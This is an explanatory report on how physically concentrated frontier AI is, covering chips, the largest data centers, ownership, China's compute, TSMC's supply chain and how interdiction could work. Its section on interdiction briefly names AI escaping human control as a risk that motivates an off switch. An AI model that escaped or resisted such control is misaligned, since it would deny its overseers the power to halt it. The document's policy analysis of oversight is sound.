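# How physically concentrated frontier AI is and what would disperse it

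## What frontier AI is made of and what it means to disperse it

Frontier AI is the most capable general AI models of a given time, together with the systems that train and run them. The companies developing it include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (the AI arm of SpaceX, formerly xAI). Much of it is heavy industry: specialised chips, the buildings that hold them, the buildings' power supply and network links, and the handful of factories that can make the chips. This industry stays where it was built, but the model itself is a file, which anyone who obtains it can copy. Arguments about whether governments could oversee or stop frontier AI depend largely on how much the model's reliance on this industry keeps it from spreading.

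### Chips, buildings and power

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia designs the best-known ones, Google designs the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a primer by the research organisation Epoch AI, a single chip draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, and a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. Most of the companies that design these chips have them made by TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, which depends on three main suppliers for fast memory and on one Dutch firm, ASML, for its most complex machines.

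Chips of different makes and years differ a good deal in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. The conversion in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic:

H100e = number of chips × (operations per second per chip ÷ operations per second of an H100)

An H100 is rated at about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second. Google's TPUv7 is rated at roughly 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit is based on data-sheet ratings, so two clusters with the same H100e can perform rather differently on a real job.

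Chips in a data center sit close together because they have to exchange data quickly. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans can't remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to large cooling units outdoors. Satellites can photograph these units, so a company will have trouble hiding the building, even if it keeps quiet about what it does inside.

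The usual measure of a site's size is its IT power, which Epoch AI defines as the power available to servers, network equipment and storage, excluding cooling and other overhead. The whole facility needs 20 to 50% more. IT power is the most the computers could draw, and average use is lower. Outsiders mostly estimate it, often by counting cooling units in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

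### The file

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters, and they hold everything the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte (8 bits) each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Developers now commonly use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, and at 4 bits the file shrinks to half a terabyte. By contrast, the largest AI sites have more than a gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 in Memphis at 1,246 megawatts, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Each gigawatt of IT power costs something like $38 billion to build and equip, according to the cost model in Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

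The comparison makes the file look more powerful than it is. A terabyte on a drive does nothing until somebody loads it onto chips.

### Why training and inference need so many chips

Training is the computation that produces the weights. The developer starts with nearly random weights, has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This process is repeated over a vast body of text. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token for a model that uses all its weights on every token. Each operation is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP is the standard measure of a training run.

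Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 xAI model, took around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single H100 running nonstop at its rated speed would take about 8,000 years to do this. A cluster of 100,000 H100e, about what xAI used, would take a month at that speed. In practice it would take longer, because chips do not sustain their rated speed.

The developer would need many chips even if time were not a constraint, because no single chip has nearly enough memory to train the model. NVIDIA gives the example of Llama-405B, which has 405 billion parameters and whose weights take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. During training, the chips must also hold the correction for each weight, running statistics that steady those corrections, and the intermediate results of the calculation. These bring the total to about 12,865 gigabytes, nearly sixteen times the size of the weights.

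Inference means running the trained model to produce output. It takes far less computing per token than training and doesn't need the extra data that training keeps in memory, but the chips' memory still has to hold the weights. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token. This saves computation but, as *FluxMoE* (2026) points out, not memory, because conventional software keeps every expert loaded in case the next token needs it.

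The number of users also affects how many chips a model needs. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (Huang, Lou and Xiao, 2026) describes how DeepSeek-V3's operators spread the model's output stage over 320 chips, with one for each of 256 experts and the rest for spare copies of the busiest experts. This arrangement is meant to answer many users quickly, and the model can run on fewer chips. But serving many users is the normal case. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that inference took about half of the company's computing capacity in 2025, with research and training taking the other half.

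### Four measures of concentration

How concentrated is all this? It depends on whether one counts by country, by owner, by site or by factory.

Customs and production records suggest that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These "hyperscalers" are the largest owners of cloud computing and data centers. Compute is much less concentrated by site. The 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracks hold an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 79%. Chip manufacturing is the most concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index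 Report 2026*.

Different measures of concentration can give different answers for the same campus. Amazon's data center at New Carlisle, Indiana, counts towards the United States by country and towards Amazon by owner, but its chips were made by TSMC, whose production is mostly in Taiwan. Anthropic trains and runs its models there but appears under none of these three measures because it rents. OpenAI also rents. Users can be far from the hardware too, since many large systems are available remotely, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes about its own map of locations.

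Outside the United States, data centers more often have owners from a different country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines who operates 775 existing and planned data center projects in other countries. American companies ran 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, which the researchers used as a proxy for compute because few projects disclose their chips. The 48% is a rough figure because the data stop in 2024 and more than a third of the value had no identifiable operator. The host government has a legal claim over a data center because the building is on its territory, and the operator's home government has another because the company is its national. Which claim prevails in practice depends on who can enforce it and whether the company cooperates.

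China's share of the world's AI compute also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5%, about half the share that the trade records place in the country. The ownership figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for those is 660,000 H100e through 2025, which would add around three percentage points and close much of the gap. The two figures come from different methods, so the remaining difference may be noise.

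These statistics on AI compute also count chips used to select advertisements, rank social media posts and run many smaller models, so a country could host many AI chips and no frontier AI. The five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Which measure matters depends on what someone wants to do. A government's shutdown order applies to its own territory and companies. A bomb or a power failure affects a single site. An earthquake or a blockade at the chip factory stops the supply of new chips but leaves every existing data center running. Its effect builds slowly because leading chips have typically been used to train frontier models until almost four years after their release.

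### Three things that can spread

"Dispersal" can refer to the spread of hardware, of copies of existing models, or of the ability to make new models. People who argue about whether AI can still be contained often have different kinds of dispersal in mind.

Hardware spreads when more countries and companies acquire chips by buying them, smuggling them or making their own. This is slow, expensive and limited by how fast factories can make chips. It also leaves traces such as shipments, power connections and construction sites.

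Copies of a model spread when someone steals its weights or when its developer publishes them for download, as with open-weight models. Chip factories don't limit how many copies can be made, although each copy needs chips to run on. Copying leaves the original in place, and nobody can be sure of having found every copy. A copy stays at the level the model had reached when it was copied unless someone improves it. Enhancing a finished model usually takes much less compute than the original training, so whoever holds the weights can adapt them to new purposes without a gigawatt site.

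The ability to make new frontier models is the hardest to spread, since it takes both chips and people who know how to use them. Enough compute for the final training run would not be enough. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went into experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. A group with just enough chips to repeat one of those runs would lack the compute that OpenAI used to work out what to run.

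These can move separately. A thief could steal last year's best model and still be unable to produce next year's. If a government halted every large training run in the world, millions of people could still be using copies of existing models.

### Interdiction, and who should want it to be possible

Physical interdiction is stopping AI work by shutting down, seizing or damaging the hardware, or by cutting it off from power, networks or supplies. It includes both a missile strike on a data center and a court order that makes a cloud company switch off one customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes a regular role of this sort for the companies that rent out compute, which would protect their customers' models from theft, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and enforce the rules when someone breaks them. Lawful interdiction can be precise and easy to reverse, but it works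 only where the law applies and the operator complies.

The case for governing AI through hardware goes back to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which gives four reasons why chips are easier to govern than AI's other inputs. Outsiders can detect them. Suppliers can deny people access to them, because a chip can only be in one place at a time. Inspectors can count them and add up their capacity. And they come from a very concentrated supply chain. Trained models, data and algorithms are much harder to regulate because they are easy to share and sharing does not use them up.

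The physical concentration of frontier AI is a central concern for people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI, meaning harm on the scale of an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. If frontier AI can run only in a limited number of large, visible places, governments know where to send inspectors and what to switch off in an emergency. They could not enforce an order to stop if capable models could run anywhere.

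But a system that is easy to halt can also be halted for bad reasons. Hospitals, armies and companies that come to depend on a few sites share those sites' weaknesses, and a country that relies on foreign compute is exposed to sabotage, price rises and political pressure. *Computing Power* also warns that restricting access to compute centralises power among the states and firms that keep their access. People who mainly fear an AI escaping control will want an off switch, while people who mainly fear a government or company that nobody can check will ask who controls the switch and whether they would ever turn off their own machines.

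## The largest AI data centers in late 2026

Companies rarely disclose how much compute they keep in one place, so most public knowledge of individual sites comes from outside estimates. The main source is Epoch AI's census of large AI data centers, which covered 99 sites in late November 2026. Claims about how few places frontier AI occupies rest mostly on this census, so their accuracy depends on its methods and gaps.

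### Counting data centers from outside

To find data centers, Epoch AI searches company announcements, news reports, social media and commercial databases, then looks at satellite images of the area. Warehouses can look similar from above, but they lack a data center's combination of large cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators and a nearby substation. The search for one data center sometimes reveals others, as when researchers looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio found Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about.

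Permits provide much of the information that photographs can't. Backup generators burn diesel, so an American data center normally needs an air quality permit, and the application often gives the owner's name, the number of planned buildings and the capacity of the generators. That capacity is often a fair guide to a site's peak power, though it is becoming less reliable for the largest sites. Companies also disclose some facts themselves, as Elon Musk has in several posts on X about SpaceXAI's two Colossus data centers.

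For most sites the power estimate starts from heat, since nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number and size of a unit's fans, along with the floor space it takes up, predict how much heat it can remove. The researchers then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

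The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The next step turns power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

An imaginary site with 100 megawatts of IT power, chips that draw 1,000 watts each and an overhead factor of 1.74, which Epoch AI uses for some servers, would hold about 57,000 chips. If each chip were worth 2.5 H100e, roughly the figure for Nvidia's recent B200, the site would have about 144,000 H100e. Usually nobody outside the company knows which chips are inside, so Epoch AI assumes they are the ones the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. The compute figures therefore depend on one more guess than the power figures.

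In the two cases where the researchers later learned a data center's true cooling capacity, their estimates were almost exactly right. Where they could compare with another figure, such as a known number of chips, the cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. But the method can fail badly. The researchers first estimated Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size, because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, even though a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

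A "data center" in the census can be a single building or a whole campus. Epoch AI groups nearby buildings that run AI hardware and share an owner or operator. It sets no strict distance limit, but the buildings are usually less than 10 kilometers apart. They don't have to share a network, so the census can't show whether all the chips at a site work together on one job. Many of the 99 sites have several buildings that could be running or shut down separately.

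Epoch AI's data center census has grown quickly. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reported that it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025. By July 2026 it covered more than 60 sites and roughly 27%, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% across 86 sites in mid-September, and the estimate for December 3 was 46%. Much of this rise comes from more searching, so it does not show that AI compute is becoming concentrated in fewer places.

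Epoch AI leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024 and acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of compute. The 99 sites it lists have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. If that is 46% of the total, roughly another 18 gigawatts is elsewhere, enough to fill about 180 sites of 100 megawatts or 370 sites of 50. The coverage estimate is loose, so the real number could be very different, but a government that wanted to inspect all AI compute should probably expect hundreds of sites.

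### The five largest sites

Four of the five largest data centers belong to hyperscalers, and SpaceXAI owns the largest. The power and compute figures below come from the late November census. The users listed are from Epoch AI's June 2026 site records and include Cursor, which makes AI coding software.

| Data center | State | Owner | Known users | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
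| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle is second by power and third by compute. It has about 790 H100e per megawatt, while the other four have between 1,100 and 1,250. Amazon uses its own Trainium chips at its sites, and the others mostly use Nvidia's.

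Together the five have about 4.4 gigawatts of IT power, or 28% of the 15.7 gigawatts in the census. Their share of the world's AI compute is smaller and harder to estimate. They hold 4.85 million H100e, and Epoch AI's latest stated global total, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, is more than 15 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that total to January 8, 2026. The world has added a great deal of compute since then, so dividing the two figures, which gives 32%, overstates the five's share.

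When the sites and the world total are compared at the same date, the five largest sites' share of the world's AI compute falls to a little over a tenth. In early January, the five largest sites of the time held about 1.65 million H100e by Epoch AI's records, or 11% of the world's 15 million. For late November, one estimate is about 13%, because the five sites have 28% of the power in a census that covers about 46% of the world's AI compute. Uncertainty about the census's coverage widens that estimate to between 8% and 22%. A second estimate uses the growth rate of the global total. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the total would have reached about 43 million H100e by late November, and the five sites would have 11% of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that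 the global total includes chips that customers have received but may not have installed, so the five sites' share of running chips is probably a little higher.

An eighth of the world's AI compute is a large share for five sites, but losing all five would leave most of the world's AI running. The loss would affect frontier developers much more. Each site serves at least one of them, and the five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that is still true, these sites could account for a quarter or more of those developers' compute.

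### Owners and tenants

The five hyperscalers' 71% share of AI compute at the end of 2025 is a loose measure of control over the chips, because Epoch AI assigns each chip to the company that seems to control it, without applying strict legal criteria. Outside investors co-own some of SpaceXAI's data centers and will co-own Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Meta has also signed rental deals with Google and with CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, and Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and lets its own customers use them.

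The AI developers that rent data centers do so from several companies. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed Anthropic as a user of six data centers owned by Amazon, SpaceXAI and the smaller cloud company Fluidstack. OpenAI was using at least five, and seven more were being built for it. These figures are minimums, because companies often keep secret who rents which data centers.

This makes it harder to stop one developer lawfully. An order to Amazon alone would not have cut off Anthropic, and an order to SpaceXAI would have hit one of Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic. But all of these owners are companies with addresses, lawyers and a great deal to lose, and most are American. The US government could easily reach three or four of them at once.

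### Countries, and the Chinese comparison

The newest country shares are still the trade-record figures of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China. In an older Epoch AI dataset of known AI chip clusters as of May 2025, the United States had about three quarters and China had 15%. The two figures for China come from different methods, so they don't show that its share fell.

China has a much larger share of the world's data center capacity than of its AI compute. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, estimate that at the end of 2026 the United States will have 56 gigawatts of data center capacity of all kinds, against more than 24 in China, about 15 in the rest of Asia and the Pacific, 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 2 in Latin America. That would give China a bit over a fifth of the total. These figures are uncertain, since published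 estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. Still, China has only a tenth of the AI compute, which suggests that it is short of advanced chips more than of places to put them.

Huawei, China's biggest AI chip designer, has a data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. US export controls limit the chips Huawei can make. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units in satellite images and looked for signs that the buildings were running, such as vapor above a cooling tower or smears of color where a fan was turning as the satellite passed. They estimate that Huawei was running about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips there and 8,000 of an older type. A 910C is worth about 0.76 H100 equivalents (H100e), and they put the site's total at 81,000 H100e, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000.

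Cottier and Bye put Horinger at about 7% of Colossus 2. This implies around 1.1 million H100e for Colossus 2, matching Epoch AI's June projection for July. Horinger's share is 5.5% if Colossus 2 has the 1,475,000 H100e given in the late November census. The share keeps changing because Colossus 2 grows in large steps.

Horinger is also less efficient. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's IT power at 170 megawatts, which works out to about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. Huawei would need about 3.1 gigawatts to match Colossus 2 with Horinger's chips.

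China may be better placed than anyone to find that much electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US*, treat China's vast expansion of power generation as its one advantage over the United States in AI. Everlyn and colleagues find that Chinese builders routinely finish 100-megawatt data centers in under a year, largely free of power constraints, labor shortages and public protests. But cheap power can't make up for a shortage of Huawei chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100e in early 2028, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 already has.

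Other Chinese sites might be somewhat larger. Cottier and Bye think two of those they examined closely probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and Epoch AI's June records list an Alibaba site at 130,000 H100e. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, has the biggest known plan. TechNode (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the project, DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia, which would eventually draw power on a gigawatt scale. DeepSeek wants the chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them. The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

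Some of the largest sites outside the United States are in Southeast Asia. In April 2026 one data center in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, had 280,000 H100e, more than three times as much as Horinger has now, and Epoch AI expected it to reach 490,000 by October. An Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam had 84,000. Everlyn and colleagues expect the capacity that Chinese hyperscalers lease overseas to double between 2026 and 2029, to almost 4 gigawatts. That excludes the hundreds of thousands of AI chips that these companies rent from Western clouds. Chinese companies can therefore control compute in countries where Beijing has no legal authority over the data center.

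Plans in the Gulf have been larger, but less has been built. In June, Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates would open in December 2026 with 250,000 H100e and reach 2 million by the start of 2028, more than any site has today. The campus has stalled, and Iranian drones have damaged other data centers in the region.

### Why the biggest sites keep growing

In September 2024 the largest AI data center was Colossus 1, with compute equal to 100,000 H100 chips. Less than 27 months later, Colossus 2 has almost fifteen times as much. That fits the trend Epoch AI reports, in which the record for compute at one site doubles every seven months. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each held the record after Colossus 1 and before Colossus 2.

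Owners build big partly because a larger site makes it easier to train more capable models. They also keep expanding existing sites. New Carlisle grew from 300,000 H100e in June 2025 to 690,000 in March 2026, and Epoch AI projects 1.7 million in March 2028. The record for power grows more slowly than the record for compute, doubling every ten months according to Epoch AI. Better chips account for the difference. At these rates, each megawatt at the record site delivers about 1.4 times as much compute as a year earlier.

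By this measure, AI compute has barely become more concentrated. The largest site had about 3% of the world's total in January 2026 and has perhaps 3.5% now, because the total has also been doubling about every seven months. There are signs that growth is slowing for both the largest site and the total. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, calculates that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023. Meta's Hyperion, the biggest site in Epoch AI's June projections, would have 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028, while the seven-month trend would require about 5.5 million. Companies may still announce a larger site, but they would have little time to build it by then.

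Construction takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), and the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. Projects can also be delayed, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. Land clearing is visible even in the free, low-resolution images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which Epoch AI uses to spot new sites, so governments would probably have a year or more of warning before a new gigawatt site starts running. An owner who loses a site and has to start again would face the same construction time.

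### What spreads the sites out

The five largest sites are in five different states. Companies build where they can get enough electricity, and many have stopped waiting for the grid to supply it. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) identified plans for 177 gigawatts of gas power for data centers' own use, nearly nine times what the 99 sites in the census could draw, including cooling. Much of it may never be built, but a company with its own gas plant has more freedom to choose a location. However, Epoch AI finds that almost every site eventually connects to the grid, even if it opens with its own power.

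Local opposition is another reason for developers to look elsewhere. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a March 2026 Gallup survey in which 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. It also cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of respondents who consider data centers mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer. So far, opposition seems to have had only a modest effect on where data centers are built. The same site's hand-checked list has eight projects that residents or courts contested, blocked or stopped, compared with 76 large sites in operation and 20 under construction. The list isn't exhaustive, and it can't include places that developers avoided because they expected opposition.

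Governments also want sites of their own. The plans that Epoch AI had recorded by mid-2025 included a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, one of up to 3 gigawatts in South Korea, and 1 gigawatt each in France and India. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. If allied countries act on this, more governments will have a large AI site on their territory. The sites that have opened are still small. A data center in Sines, Portugal, that Microsoft uses had about 32,000 H100e in April 2026, with 470,000 projected for late 2027. Companies have also proposed data centers in orbit, but Epoch AI's census includes none.

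Within the United States, the sites are spread unevenly. Of the 99 sites in the census, 37 are in five states: Texas has 15, Ohio and Virginia have 7 each, and Nebraska and Iowa have 4 each. Epoch AI finds many new sites clustered near major power infrastructure and fiber networks in the Midwest and the South. Two campuses with different owners may therefore rely on the same regional grid, and a power shortage or a change in state law could affect both. The pattern differs from the older internet industry's. Northern Virginia still leads the world in data center capacity of all kinds, according to TechRadar's *America now dominates the world's biggest AI data centers*, but none of the five largest AI sites is in Virginia.

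## Taiwan and the rest of the chip supply chain

The five largest AI data centers are in five different American states, but almost all of their chips came from TSMC, which has most of its factories in Taiwan. TSMC and its suppliers in the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States largely determine how much AI compute the world will have next year.

### From design to rack

Nvidia's B300, one of the company's main chips in 2026, contains two large pieces of silicon, called logic dies, that do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of fast memory beside them. Nvidia designs the chip and pays other companies to make it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's designs accounted for over 66% of the AI compute in use in late 2025. Google shipped the second-largest number of chips, mostly for its own data centers.

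Chipmakers print circuits using lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern of light onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that yields many dies. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and can print features smaller than a virus. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes them, and one of its machines weighs 165 tons.

TSMC runs these machines in its chip factories, called fabs. Each generation of manufacturing has a label in nanometers (nm), and a smaller number means denser circuits. The B300's dies belong to the 4 nm generation, while newer chips such as Nvidia's Rubin and Google's TPUv7 use 3 nm. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

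The memory comes from other companies. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of ordinary memory dies with a very wide connection that moves data quickly to the logic dies. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, but repeated gluts bankrupted most of them.

These three companies ship their stacks to TSMC, which mounts them next to the logic dies on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, a packaging method it calls CoWoS. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* finds that TSMC essentially controls the world's CoWoS capacity. Memory from South Korea therefore usually has to pass through a TSMC plant before it becomes part of an AI chip.

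The last step is to mount the finished chips on boards and build the boards into racks. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this work, though they also have plants in other countries. In late 2025 the United States imported more goods from Taiwan than from China for the first time in decades. Tom's Hardware's *US imports from Taiwan now exceed imports from China* attributes the change largely to AI servers. Assembly needs neither EUV machines nor a fab's ultra-clean rooms, so companies could move it much faster than the earlier steps.

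### What limits output

EUV lithography is the most concentrated step, since ASML is the only supplier of the machines. But fabs can keep using the machines they already have, so a halt at ASML would slow the building of new fabs well before it affected existing ones. A halt at TSMC would disrupt chip supply sooner, because TSMC both makes the logic dies and does the packaging for nearly every leading AI chip.

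The part in shortest supply has changed from year to year, and the table helps explain why. It covers Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest American chip designers. The shares of world supply come from Epoch AI's analysis of 2025 production, and the cost shares come from a second Epoch AI analysis.

| Part of the chip | Main makers | Share of world supply used by the four designers, 2025 | Share of their component costs, late 2025 |
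|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic dies | TSMC | about 12% | 13–14% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | over 90% | 63% |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | over 90% | 15% |

Phones, PCs and other products used most of the advanced logic, so an AI company that wanted more could outbid the makers of those products. AI companies could hardly do this for memory and packaging, because AI chips already used nearly all of both. To get more, they had to wait for new factories.

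Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC raised its packaging capacity from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, the shortage eased, and memory became the tightest constraint. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) predicts that the memory bottleneck will last through 2027, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. According to CNAS, making a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes three to four times as many wafers as making a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so expanding HBM production leaves less memory for phones and laptops. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025.

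During 2026 advanced logic chips became scarce too. AI companies have grown so fast that they can no longer get enough by outbidding phone makers. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3 nm lines have run near or above their planned capacity since late 2025, partly because the company has put off maintenance, and that customers have booked its 2 nm capacity through 2028. In October, TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, 2026).

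Memory and advanced logic both limit output at the end of 2026, and it is hard to tell which limits it more. CNAS concludes that chips have replaced electricity, the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, as the main limit on new AI compute. Part of the shortage arose because TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. They had expanded too much after the pandemic and worried that demand for AI might also fade.

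### Stock and flow

Each year's production adds to the stock of chips already in data centers. According to Epoch AI, companies had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which roughly 16 million were running. The second figure assumes that chips start running about three months after they are sold. Emberson's growth rate of 3.3-fold a year implies that the total sold was about 6 million a year earlier, so companies bought about 14 million in 2025.

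Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will produce 23 million H100e in 2026, more than all chip designers combined had sold before then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of Google's TPUs by Broadcom, its manufacturing partner, at 2 million H100e in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second.

If chip production stopped, existing data centers would keep running and new chips would keep arriving for a while. TSMC makes the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, so a stoppage in logic alone would take about four months to affect deliveries. Chips take another three months to go from sale to operation, so data centers might keep growing for around seven months. That period would be shorter if packaging stopped too, because packaging happens only about eight weeks before shipment.

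After that, the stock of AI chips would stop growing, and chips that failed would no longer be replaced. The stock would probably shrink slowly at first because most of it is young. Epoch AI notes that chips shipped in the last two years make up a large majority of all AI compute, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

The larger loss would be the chips that were never made. If the compute added each quarter kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, one year's production would exceed all previous sales combined, so a one-year stoppage would leave the world with less than half the compute it would otherwise have had. To do a much larger training run, a developer would have to take chips away from other uses, including serving its own paying customers. This would be a serious problem for anyone planning the next year's model, though people using existing models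 would hardly notice for some months.

### Moving production out of Taiwan

TSMC's first fab in Arizona already makes 4 nm chips, the same generation as Nvidia's Blackwell. CNAS counts five more planned fabs there, in a $165 billion program. In July 2026 TSMC added another $100 billion to its American investment, which could pay for about four more fabs, according to TechNews' *台積電加碼美國投資 1,000 億美元！估有望再增建 4 座晶圓廠* (2026). TSMC is installing equipment in the second Arizona fab and has moved up the start of volume production there to the third quarter of 2027.

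But TSMC is expanding faster in Taiwan than abroad. On its October 2026 earnings call, the company said it would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, as 张 reported in *台积电法说会*. That puts about 70% of the new plants in Taiwan. Unless the overseas plants are much bigger than the Taiwanese ones, TSMC's production will remain mostly in Taiwan.

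Cost is one reason. TSMC's managers say that overseas fabs are still more expensive to run and will reduce its profit margins for several years. Customers seem willing to pay anyway, since they have fully booked the planned fourth Arizona fab, which wasn't yet under construction when CNAS wrote about it in May. TSMC is also evaluating sites in Texas and is in talks about Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk's companies plan to build. Wei insists that TSMC would have to operate any shared plant, so even Terafab might add a location but not an independent manufacturer.

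A chip made in Arizona can still depend on Taiwan for packaging. TSMC plans to build packaging plants in the US, but its first Arizona fab opened before any of them, so the AI dies made there had to be shipped to Taiwan to be packaged. Most high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is already made outside Taiwan, but it is of little use for leading AI chips until TSMC packages it.

A new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, according to CNAS. TSMC can be quicker in Taiwan. In October 2026 it announced an additional 3 nm fab in Tainan, where it plans volume production in the first half of 2028. Both timelines are for a company that is expanding while its other fabs, suppliers and engineers operate normally. Replacing a leading fab after an earthquake or a war would probably take at least as long. Replacing several at once would take longer, since all of them would need EUV machines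 from ASML.

### Huawei's separate supply chain

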